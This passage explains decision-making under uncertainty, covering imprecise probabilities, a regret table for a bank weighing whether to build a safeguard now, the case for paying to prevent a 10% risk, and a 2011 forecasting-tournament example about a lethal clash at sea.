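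Imprecise probabilities can be used to justify inaction. A director who will fund the safeguard only if every probability in the range supports it can always block it by widening the range. But doing nothing also needs justification, and the range doesn't support that choice either, because at 53% it is a serious mistake. The bank needs a rule for such cases and should choose it before anyone knows which option the rule will favour.

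One approach is robust decision-making, in which planners test each option in many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in all of them, rather than the best option under a single forecast. A simple version compares regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including any loss from the attack.

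| Plan | Fast progress | On-trend or slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Build now | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare now, finish if a sign appears | 60 with a timely sign, 102 without | 2 | 42 |

Building now has the smallest worst-case regret, at 10. Preparing and waiting is better if the bank trusts the sign, but has the largest regret if the sign fails to appear, so the choice between them depends on how reliable the sign is. Planners can then look for a better plan, such as preparing now and starting the work in June 2027 unless the evidence by then is reassuring.

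But ignoring probabilities altogether can lead to absurd spending. If fast progress had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the regrets would be the same but the expected saving would be only 0.05. Robust methods still need a judgement about which futures are plausible enough to include. They work best when a rough range of probabilities rules out some plans and regret then helps decide between the rest.

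### Acting on a 10% risk

Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance expects it not to happen, but can still sensibly pay to prevent it, just as homeowners insure against fires that most of them will never have. If the bank has a 10% chance of losing 100, a safeguard that halves the loss saves it 5 on average, so the safeguard is worth buying if it costs 4 but not if it costs 10.

Suppose the bank faces ten unrelated risks of this kind and buys a safeguard against each, spending 40 in all. On average, one of the ten disasters happens, so the safeguards save 50 and nine of them look like a waste of money afterwards. There is a 35% chance that none of the disasters happens. A critic who then calls the bank alarmist is judging it by the outcome, when he should ask whether 10% was a reasonable estimate and 4 a reasonable price.

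The same mistake can discredit good forecasters. In September 2011, forecasters in the tournament were asked to estimate the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered that figure as weeks passed without a lethal clash. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained individuals, although training and teamwork improved accuracy across the whole tournament.
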